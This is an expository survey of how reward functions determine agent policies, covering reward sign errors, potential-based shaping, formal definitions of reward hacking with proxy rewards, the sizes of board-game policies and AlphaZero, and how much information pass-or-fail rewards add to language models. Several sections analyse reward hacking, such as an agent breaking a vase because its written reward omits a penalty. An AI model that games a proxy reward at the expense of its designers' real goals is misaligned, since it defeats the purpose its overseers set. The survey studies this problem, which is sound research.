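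The game with a pile of stones is small enough to compare the two policies exactly. When taking the last stone wins, the winning policy is to leave a multiple of three. Swapping the signs of the reward makes taking the last stone lose, and the winning policy is then to leave one more than a multiple of three. With five stones, the player should take two in the original game and one in the reversed game. The two policies are equally simple, and an agent given the swapped signs by mistake would play the reversed game perfectly.

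As text, R and −R differ by a character or two, so their description lengths are almost equal. But for a single agent, a policy that maximises −R minimises R, so no policy does worse under R. Campolo's warning is correct for errors of this sort. The loss bound still holds, but it is too loose to be useful here, because swapping +1 and −1 changes the final reward by 2, the whole difference between winning and losing. Other edits of the same length are harmless. For example, raising the reward for leaving the maze from 1 to 2 doesn't change the optimal policy.

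Forgetting a term is also usually a large error. Suppose a vase stands on the middle square of the three-by-three maze, and the reward function omits the 0.5 penalty the designer would want for breaking it. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 gives a bound of 10, in a maze where the best return is 1. Four of the six shortest routes from the bottom left corner cross the middle square. All six earn the same return under the written reward, so the vase survives only if the tie rule happens to pick one of the other two.

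Here the agent could have spared the vase without losing any of the written reward. Xu proves that a policy is always suboptimal for the full reward if the agent sometimes reaches a state where some action is optimal under the written reward and taking it would do better on the missing term than continuing with the current policy. In this maze, any penalty for breaking the vase, however small, would fix the problem. Suppose instead that the route through the vase takes four moves and the way round takes six. Breaking the vase now earns more of the written reward, 0.729 compared with 0.590. If the agent reaches the vase on its second move, the penalty must exceed about 0.15 to change the optimal policy.

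Xu cites work on a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained with a reward for correct reasoning. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from about 14% to 28%. The reward had no term for the user's constraints, such as format and length, and the share of answers that satisfied all of them fell from about 16% to 10%.

### Changes that leave the optimal policy alone

A reward function can also change enormously without affecting the optimal policy, but adding rewards for progress can change that policy. Designers often want to add them because a sparse reward gives a learner little to go on. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example in which an agent has to move along a row of states to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100, with no discounting. If a designer adds 3 for each move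 towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the agent can earn more by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. A simulated bicycle in a 1998 experiment circled its starting point for much the same reason.

The slides present a remedy by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

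F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If potentials rise by 3 with each state towards the goal, shaping adds 3 to the reward for a move forward and subtracts 3 for a move back. These changes cancel over a round trip, so its total reward is still −2.

The general proof is that the extra rewards cancel. Along a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

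Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The last term is 0 if the run ends, provided that the designer gives final states a potential of 0, and it shrinks to 0 if the run never ends, because γᵀ does. The return from s₀ therefore falls by Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. All policies keep their order, and as Klassen points out, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. The potentials, and therefore ε, can be in the millions without changing the optimal policy.

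In the corridor of four squares, the optimal values themselves make an ideal potential:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| New reward for moving right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New reward for moving left | −0.073 | −0.154 | −0.171 | −0.19 |

The agent can now choose correctly by looking only at its next reward, but the designer has to solve the problem to find these potentials. Given the corridor, the new reward function is longer only by the code for value iteration, so its description length hardly grows. The computation moves from the planner to the reward function. In practice, designers use a rough guess, such as the distance to the exit, instead of the exact values.

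Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial estimates of the action values come from the potential makes the same updates, throughout learning, as one that receives the shaping rewards. Ng and colleagues also show that F must have the potential-based form for the guarantee to hold without any knowledge of the environment. For any other form, there is some environment in which the extra rewards change the optimal policy.

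With a known environment, more changes are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue them:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential-based shaping.
- Moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. An action that leads to one of two states with equal chances can pay 1 and 0, or 0.5 in both cases.
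- Any change at all to the reward for a transition that can't happen.

They also describe all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies. Each such change gives every state s a new value Ψ(s), which can be any number. Under the new rewards, every previously optimal action achieves exactly Ψ(s), counting the discounted value of the next state, and every other action falls short by any amount. The random penalties for moving left in the corridor of 1,000 squares were a change of this kind.

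An agent's policy reveals more about its reward when its choices are partly random. Skalse and colleagues prove that the optimal policy with an entropy bonus determines the reward function except for potential-based shaping and redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes this policy less random, though it would leave an ordinary optimal policy unchanged, so the size of the rewards matters as well as their proportions.

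Scaling and potential-based shaping remain safe if the environment changes, as long as the discount factor stays the same, but the other changes to the reward may not. For example, a bug could assign a reward of −50 to jumping straight from square 1 of the corridor to the exit, and nobody would notice while the jump was impossible. If someone later builds a door there, the agent will not use it. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions that are equivalent in one environment can differ in any way for the actions whose results are different in another.

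### Proxies for the reward the designer wants

Often nobody can write down the true reward, so the designer optimises a proxy instead. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when this is completely safe. They call the two reward functions hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward.

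Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Ignoring small differences between the rooms' true rewards can also make a proxy hackable. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen's true reward is 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, though their true rewards total 2.5.

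Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. For example, one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with a probability of 0.9. The first policy scores higher on the proxy that ignores the kitchen, 1 to 0.9, but lower on the true reward, 1 to 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite environment where policies may choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. A return is a weighted sum of rewards, with the discounted visits to each state and action as the weights. Small changes to the policy can move these weights in any direction the environment allows, so unless the two reward functions point the same way, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. The result also holds among policies that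 score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, and among policies that are nearly deterministic, because small changes in every direction are still available.

If only finitely many policies are available, such as the deterministic ones, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. One can be found by gradually changing the true reward until two policies are about to swap order. The two must be tied at that point, and an unhackable proxy is allowed to tie policies that the true reward ranks differently. A proxy that only adds ties, without separating any policies that the true reward ranks equally, doesn't always exist.

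The theorem doesn't account for the size of the loss. A proxy that differs from the true reward by a billionth is almost always hackable, but by the earlier bound, optimising it loses at most two billionths divided by 1−γ. The definition also counts policies that do badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which are rarely a danger. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They say that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy needn't lead to hacking.

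Still, the result matters for short reward functions because it implies that a reward for a narrow task is a hackable proxy for a reward that includes wider values. A designer therefore can't rely on the narrowness of the task to keep the agent from violating those values. Skalse and colleagues also cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a proxy that covers only some of the things that matter can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The proof assumes that each good thing adds less value the more of it there already is, and that producing more of one takes more and more away from the others.

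The loss bound needs a limit on the largest error, but designers of learned reward functions usually know only the average error on some data. Suppose an agent makes one choice among 1,000 actions whose true rewards are 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999. A learned reward function gets all of them right except the worst, which it scores as 1. If the data covers the actions equally, the average error is 0.001 and the correlation between learned and true rewards is 0.994. The optimal policy for the learned reward still chooses the worst action. If the data contains that action less often, the average error is even smaller, but the loss is the same.

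*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking with this problem in mind. It starts from a base policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy. In the example, an agent that chooses at random earns about 0.5 and the optimised agent earns 0, so this counts as hacking. If a proxy reduces the agent's return by a billionth but the agent still does better than the base policy, that isn't hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this less strict definition and proves that the reward functions its method produces aren't hackable in this sense.

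## Board games: the measured sizes of rules, tables and trained networks

The proofs give bounds on the sizes of rewards and policies, but no measurements of real ones. Board games are easy to measure because their rules are short and complete, and people have computed perfect play or trained very strong players for several of them.

### Tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions that can arise in play, including the empty board. The game is over in 958 of them, so a policy needs a move for the other 4,520. Four bits are enough to name one of nine squares, so the full table takes 18,080 bits, or 2,260 bytes. Treating rotated and reflected boards as the same position reduces the table to 627 entries, or 314 bytes, plus some code for rotating and reflecting the board.

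This Python program also plays perfectly:

```
W=7,56,448,73,146,292,273,84
def v(x,o):
 if any(o&w==w for w in W):return-1
 return max([-v(o,x|1<<i)for i in range(9)if(x|o)>>i&1<1]or[0])
def m(x,o):return max((-v(o,x|1<<i),i)for i in range(9)if(x|o)>>i&1<1)[1]
```

The number x marks the squares held by the player to move, and o marks the opponent's, with one bit per square. W lists the eight winning lines. The function v computes the minimax value of a position. It returns −1 if the opponent has just completed a line, 0 if the board is full, and otherwise the value of the best move. The function m picks that move.

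The whole program has 214 characters, about a tenth of the bytes in the full table. The reward function is the first and third lines, which total 63 characters. But to choose the opening move, the program has to evaluate 549,945 positions, many of them repeatedly, while a player with the table reads one entry.

In such a small game, whether the program is shorter than the table depends on how tersely someone writes it. A classroom version by Making With Code has 97 lines and takes up 4.5 KiB with its comments, twice the size of the table, and it doesn't include the rules.

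Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares a minimax player with a lookup table when the rules suddenly change so that three in a row loses. Changing one character in the program above, from "return-1" to "return 1", makes it play the reversed game perfectly. A player with the old table still completes a line whenever it can, which now loses the game.

The comparison is a little unfair to the table, because only the minimax player gets the new rules. If nobody edited the program, it would lose too. The real difference is in the size of the repair, which is one character for the program and a recomputed table for the other player. A commenter objected that something goal-directed must have gone into making the table. Shah agreed that some goal picks out this table from all the possible ones, but replied that the goal need not be inside the player. (He also remarked that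 the "giant" table is "not that giant".)

### Solved games stored as tables

In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to get four in a line wins. Changing the win test and the list of legal moves turns the tic-tac-toe program into a perfect Connect Four player of under 250 characters, but it would take impractically long to choose its first move. The game has about 4.5 trillion positions.

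Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed whether each Connect-Four position is a win, a draw or a loss. The calculation took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the resulting table takes up 89.6 GB. The table needs only about 0.16 bits per position because Böck used binary decision diagrams, which store repeated patterns once.

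A much smaller table is nearly as useful as the 89.6 GB one, adding only a few seconds of search per move. Böck explains that John Tromp had earlier stored results only for positions eight moves into the game, since a search can solve any later position in seconds. There are about 184,000 eight-move positions, so at two bits each they fit in under 50 kilobytes.

Programmers have solved chess endgames with few pieces by backward induction from checkmate. Any position the calculation never marks as won or lost is a draw. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the tables for fewer pieces must be computed first.

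There are 423,836,835,667,331 legal chess positions with seven pieces, including kings, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The Syzygy tables cover them all in 18.4 TB, or about 0.35 bits per position. Bojun Guo generated them over five months in 2018 on two machines, one of which ran 384 threads. The generator, by Ronald de Man, is open source. Even if its code filled a megabyte, the tables would be 18 million times larger, but their description length can't exceed that of the program that prints them.

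A chess policy needs slightly more than a list of wins, draws and losses. In tic-tac-toe every move fills a square, so a player who keeps choosing winning positions must eventually win, but a chess player could move a rook back and forth forever without spoiling a won position. The Syzygy tables include a second set of files that give the distance to the next capture or pawn move, and a player who keeps reducing that distance makes progress. In the longest case, the defender holds out for 1,034 half-moves (single moves by one side) before White can make a winning capture. The checkmate reward therefore determines what to do more than 500 moves in advance. Under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, the same position is a draw.

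Syzygy's files are compact partly because they leave information out. An older seven-piece set, Lomonosov, takes 100 TB by revoof's figure and 140 TB by others, but it stores the number of moves to checkmate, which Syzygy does not. Syzygy's distance files also cover only one of the two sides to move. The Chessprogramming wiki reports de Man's estimate that including both would double the size of the six-piece tables. No format that has to return any entry quickly can come close to the description length, because unpacking the shortest description would mean repeating months of computation.

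With eight pieces there are about 38 quadrillion positions, some 90 times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* says that full eight-piece tables are not on the horizon, but describes a partial set of 63 TiB that Marc Bourzutschky computed. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and a capture leads to the seven-piece tables, so the calculation never needs the missing eight-piece positions. The set contains only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach in real games, so a policy can be useful while being much smaller than a complete one.

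### AlphaZero

Chess as a whole has roughly 10⁴⁷ positions, far too many for any table. AlphaZero instead approximates good play with a neural network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, v. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the training as a loop:

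1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, which uses the network to decide which continuations to examine, and this gives improved move probabilities **π**.
2. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.
3. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖², and the program plays the next games with the updated network.

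The first term moves the estimate towards the actual result, the second moves the network's choice of moves towards the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. The reward appears in the loss only as z, and everything else the network learns about a position comes from the search and the rules.

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, AlphaZero, and the same network architecture for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and trained a separate network for each game. Between games they changed only the rules, the encoding of boards and moves, and the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion program, after four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish without losing any.

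*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, estimates that shogi has 10⁷¹ positions, 10²⁴ times as many as chess. The same network architecture played both games, so a network's stored size depends mainly on its designers' choices rather than on the number of positions.

In Byrnes's example, the chess player has a billion parameters. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the real networks had 27.6 million parameters and trained on 44 million games. At four bytes per parameter, a network of that size takes up about 110 MB.

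The policy that beat Stockfish was the network plus a search program and a minute of thinking time. The network is much weaker without search. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's Elo rating was 1777 when it played the move the network ranked highest, 1992 when it chose by the network's estimates of the result, and 2470 when it searched with 400 simulations per move. A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91%.

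This puts AlphaZero somewhere between Shah's two players. If delivering checkmate lost the game, the search would score finished games correctly once it was given the new rules. But it rarely reaches the end of a game, and for unfinished games it would rely on a network that still gives high scores to positions that were winning under the old rules. The designers would have to train a new network, using nearly the same code.

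### Chess networks without search, up to 2026

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of a chess program's search a network could replace. They took positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish evaluate every legal move, and trained transformers (the architecture behind language models) to predict the 15 billion results. The transformers therefore learned by imitating a strong program rather than by reinforcement learning. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there, and it didn't match Stockfish. It can't have memorised its moves, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

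More parameters don't reliably mean stronger play. When *CHSM8* (2026) rated the same models again in games against Stockfish, the 9-million-parameter model scored 2403, the 136-million one 2584 and the 270-million one 2505. Architecture can matter more. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, gained over 100 points when a transformer with 191 million parameters replaced an older type of network with 195 million. With Chessformer models, Leela also beat Stockfish in the final of a computer chess cup.

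Some networks trained by self-play now reach grandmaster level without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one of Leela's networks that does so with a single pass per move. Search still improves play greatly. The model in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is rated 1,658 on its own and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

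The choice of test also affects these comparisons. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), one training method raised a network's accuracy on chess puzzles from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest gain in the study, but lowered its playing strength by 258 points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a standard rating list for full programs that rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026. Ratings from different lists and tournaments aren't comparable.

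The main figures are:

| Stored policy | Positions | Rules and reward | Stored size | Work to produce it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe table | 5,478 | 214 characters, including minimax | 2,260 bytes | seconds | perfect |
| Connect Four table | 4.5 × 10¹² | under 250 characters, including minimax | 89.6 GB | 47 hours on one core | perfect |
| Seven-piece chess tables | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | a few hundred bytes | 18.4 TB | five months on two machines | perfect |
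| AlphaZero's chess network | about 10⁴⁷ | a few hundred bytes | 27.6 million parameters, about 110 MB | under a day on about 5,000 chips | superhuman with search |
| Largest searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | about 10⁴⁷ | a few hundred bytes | 270 million parameters, about 1.1 GB | 8,864 days of Stockfish analysis, plus training | grandmaster level in fast games against people |

The estimate for the rules of chess comes from Finzi and colleagues. The network for all of chess is over 100,000 times smaller than the tables for seven pieces, because it doesn't have to be right in every position.

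### How self-play can add information without outside data

AlphaZero trained on no human games, so by the standard theory of information its training added almost no information. Yet its networks play far better than a program that has only the rules and a minute of computing time.

The endgame tables are a similar case but seem less mysterious. They follow entirely from the rules, but they are worth downloading because recreating them would take months of computing. AlphaZero's network also saves computing time, by storing the results of earlier computation in a compressed and approximate form.

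Finzi and colleagues make this precise by defining information relative to a time limit T. Suppose someone wants to record data X as briefly as possible, using a program P that predicts it. The record has two parts, the program itself and the corrections for whatever it fails to predict. Let P* be the program that minimises the expected total

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

among all programs that run within time T. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and the expected length of the corrections is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much time can use, and the entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

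For a million coin flips, the best program assigns equal probability to heads and tails, so the epiplexity is tiny and the entropy is a million bits. A cryptographic generator can stretch a random seed of a few hundred bits into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The description length is only a few hundred bits plus the length of the generator's code, but Finzi and colleagues prove that for fast observers the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. A deterministic computation can therefore create information in this sense, if secure generators exist. But this information is useless noise with almost no epiplexity, so the proof doesn't explain how a network learns to play chess.

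In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of cells after 64 steps of the cellular automaton rule 54. Some predicted the final row directly, and others wrote out intermediate rows first. With little compute, the direct networks did better, and their estimated epiplexity grew with compute as they learned more of the patterns that the rule produces. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned to apply the short rule. Minimax resembles the step-by-step networks, and AlphaZero's network resembles the direct ones. On this account, the computation during self-play produced the information in AlphaZero's network, and an observer with unlimited computing power would not need that information.

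Nobody can search through all programs to find P*, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. Their simplest method subtracts the final loss from the loss on each new example and adds up the differences. If a network needs 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits to encode four successive examples and its final loss is 2 bits, the estimate is 3 + 1 = 4 bits. A more rigorous method trains a second network on the first one's outputs and counts the bits needed to specify that training. It usually gives an estimate several times lower.

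By the more rigorous method, English text contained more epiplexity than the same amount of data from chess games, and small images contained the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. The chess games were human games from Lichess, and Finzi and colleagues give no estimate for AlphaZero. Their theory doesn't provide one either, because their existence proof guarantees only an amount of epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of the data's size. For a billion bits of data, that would be some constant times about 30 bits. The network takes up 110 MB, but no one has measured how much of that is knowledge of chess.

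## Language model experiments: how much a pass-or-fail reward adds to a model

AlphaZero's networks started from random parameters, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a base model, a network already trained to predict text on trillions of tokens. The finished policy has billions of parameters, but the model learned most of what they encode before the first reward. Several groups have tried to measure how much the rewards add.

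### Training with verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward is one that a fixed rule computes, for example by comparing the model's answer with a known answer or by running its code on a set of tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train a model called R1-Zero. The state is the question plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network's probabilities for that token. Each training step has four parts:

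1. The program picks 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each.
2. A rule scores every answer. It adds, with equal weight, a reward for a correct final result and a reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags.
3. For each question, the program subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers from each answer's reward and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
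4. Training changes the parameters so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages become less likely.

Suppose the reward depends only on correctness and 4 of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a right answer gets the same advantage, including tokens that didn't help. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

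Methods of this kind are called policy gradients. For an answer y to a question x with advantage A, the basic update is

A · ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the answer more likely. DeepSeek's version, GRPO, also limits how far training can push a probability before the model writes new answers, and penalises drift from a reference model.

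R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although the reward has no term for either habit. Guo and colleagues avoided learned graders for these tasks because they had found such graders vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

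### The answer key is part of the reward

A reward function for mathematics can compare a model's answer with the correct one in a few lines of code, but it also needs an answer key, which counts as part of the function's description. A reward function for chess needs no further data because the rules determine who has won.

The answer key can be far longer than the grading rule. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used 456,285 mathematics questions. In the AIME, a mathematics competition, each answer is a whole number below 1,000, which takes about 10 bits to store. If every answer in their set were that short, the key would take about 4.6 million bits, or 570 kilobytes. Their programming set has 504,885 tasks, each with its own tests, which probably take up much more space.

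This is the answer key's stored size. Its description length given the questions may be much smaller, because a short program with unlimited time could work out many of the answers. Such a program couldn't work out the answers to medical and legal questions, which depend on facts about the world that the questions don't contain.

### About one bit per episode

*LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that a policy gradient method learns at most about one bit from each episode (one attempt at a question). A model may therefore not learn everything in a long answer key.

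Each update is a direction multiplied by a single number, the advantage. The direction depends on the answer and the current network, which both exist before the program computes any reward. Only the advantage depends on the reward function, so the update can't carry more information about the reward function than the advantage does. If the advantage can take B values, the update carries at most log₂ B bits of that information, or one bit for pass or fail, however many parameters the model has.

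One of the company's experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. R1-Zero made 10,400 × 32 × 16 attempts, or about 5.3 million, so its rewards could supply at most 5.3 million bits. Supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts, supplies some information with every token, but when an episode runs to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning supplies roughly a thousand times less per token.

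These figures are upper limits. A model that never succeeds, for example, gets the same reward every time and so learns nothing. Thinking Machines notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients, because an algorithm that learns to predict its environment could learn much more from each episode.

The bit count in this argument also includes only information about the reward function. AlphaZero's reward function is tiny, yet training transformed its network, so a low bit count doesn't prove that training changes a model only slightly. Researchers have to measure the change directly to know how large it is.

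### Training with small adapters

One way to measure the change is to restrict it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each matrix W of the original network and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, and training adjusts only B and A, which are thin matrices. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-1 correction is the product of one column and one row, which together have 8,192 entries.

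A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has about 3 million parameters. In the company's experiments on two sets of mathematics problems, training only this adapter gave the same accuracy as training every parameter, to within the noise in the results. A second model, trained on a larger and harder set of problems, learned at almost the same rate with adapters of different sizes as with full training, and it learned to backtrack and check its work with either method. In supervised training on large datasets, however, small adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

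This agrees with the bit count but doesn't test it closely, because three million parameters at 16 bits each hold 48 million bits, 150 times as many as the rewards could supply.

### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method they call TinyLoRA. It first finds, for each matrix W, the few directions in which W acts most strongly. The correction is then

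W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe those directions and are computed from W. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many weight matrices can share. The best-known experiment uses 13 of these numbers for the whole network, which take up 26 bytes at two bytes each.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters and had already been tuned to follow instructions. Before further training, it scored 76% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Adjusting 13 numbers raised the score to 91% with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised training. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

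The paper's text and graphs put the untrained model at 76% on GSM8K, but a table in the same paper lists it at 88.2%, a figure that Morris and colleagues took from an earlier study. The table lists 91.8% after training 13 parameters on a harder set of problems, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. The two set-ups differ, and some of the 15 points may come from learning to answer in the expected format.

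The result holds up better on the harder tests in the table. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters trained, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain from training all of them.

The 26 bytes leave out nearly everything needed to run the policy. The base model takes up about 15 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, nearly 600 million times as much. Someone rebuilding the trained model also needs the code that computes U, Σ and V, the random matrices or the seed that generates them, and the rule for sharing the 13 numbers. In the notation for description length, the experiment shows that

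K(trained model | base model) ≤ 208 bits + c

where c covers this code. It gives no such limit for K(trained model) on its own.

The 13 numbers have only 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, so for any setting to work well, the base model must already be close to solving the problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training changes its style, for instance by making it write longer answers. Their comparison of model sizes fits this, since larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance.

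The result depends on the model, though. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. They tested the models only on mathematics.

### Using compression to prove that training generalises

Zhu, Alur and Kang had a different reason for making the change small. If a model does well on its training questions, it may simply have fitted those questions. But if only a few thousand bits specify the trained change, there are too few possible changes for one of them to fit hundreds of thousands of questions by luck. Their theorem turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

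accuracy on new questions ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

For mathematics, the trained change had a size of C = 7,726 bits, and training used m = 456,285 questions with n = 64 answers sampled for each. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 8.6 percentage points. Measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 questions instead of all of them adds another 2.2 points. With an adapter of 3 million 16-bit parameters, the penalty would exceed 600 points, which would make the guarantee useless.

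To get such small changes, the researchers first trained a teacher by ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. They then trained a student, made from the same base model, to imitate the teacher using a TinyLoRA adapter with 3,984 trained numbers. They rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the list. The compressed lists took 3,426 bits for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge, 7,726 for mathematics and 7,987 for database queries, or between 0.4 and 1 kilobyte. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Their guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the base model's accuracy across the four subjects.

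Like the 26-byte count, this count leaves out the base model, the positions of the adapters, the directions computed from the original matrices and the random seed. It also leaves out the teacher, which is legitimate because the theorem doesn't depend on how anyone found the change. But the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token, so it received much more than one bit per episode. When Zhu, Alur and Kang trained the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning, the guarantees were 15% lower on average. The experiment shows that about a kilobyte is enough to describe a useful change, but not that it's easy to find one by training on pass-or-fail rewards alone.

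The sizes can be compared with the most that the rewards could have supplied:

| Training run | Ceiling from pass-or-fail rewards | Size of the trained change |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, rank-1 adapter | 320,000 bits | 3 million parameters |
| Morris and colleagues, GSM8K | 90,000 bits | 208 bits |
| Zhu, Alur and Kang, mathematics | about 100,000 bits, for the teacher | 7,726 bits, for the student |
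| R1-Zero | 5.3 million bits | not measured |

The change in the second and third rows is far smaller than the ceiling, so most episodes can't have added a separate bit of information to the final model. Many rewards repeat information from earlier ones, for example that careful answers are more often right.

### Is this kind of training starved of information?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning's low bit rate will limit what it can achieve. In pre-training, each token gives the model up to 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits later in training. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets one bit. For long tasks such as software projects, Ord thinks a million tokens is a reasonable guess. Reinforcement learning therefore supplies between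 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per unit of computing than pre-training.

Even one bit per episode is optimistic. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result of an attempt carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.08 when p is 1%, and 0.01 when p is 0.1%. Supervised training works the other way round, because a model that gave the correct answer a probability of only 1% learns 6.6 bits on being shown it. Pass-or-fail rewards are least informative on the problems that the model most needs to learn.

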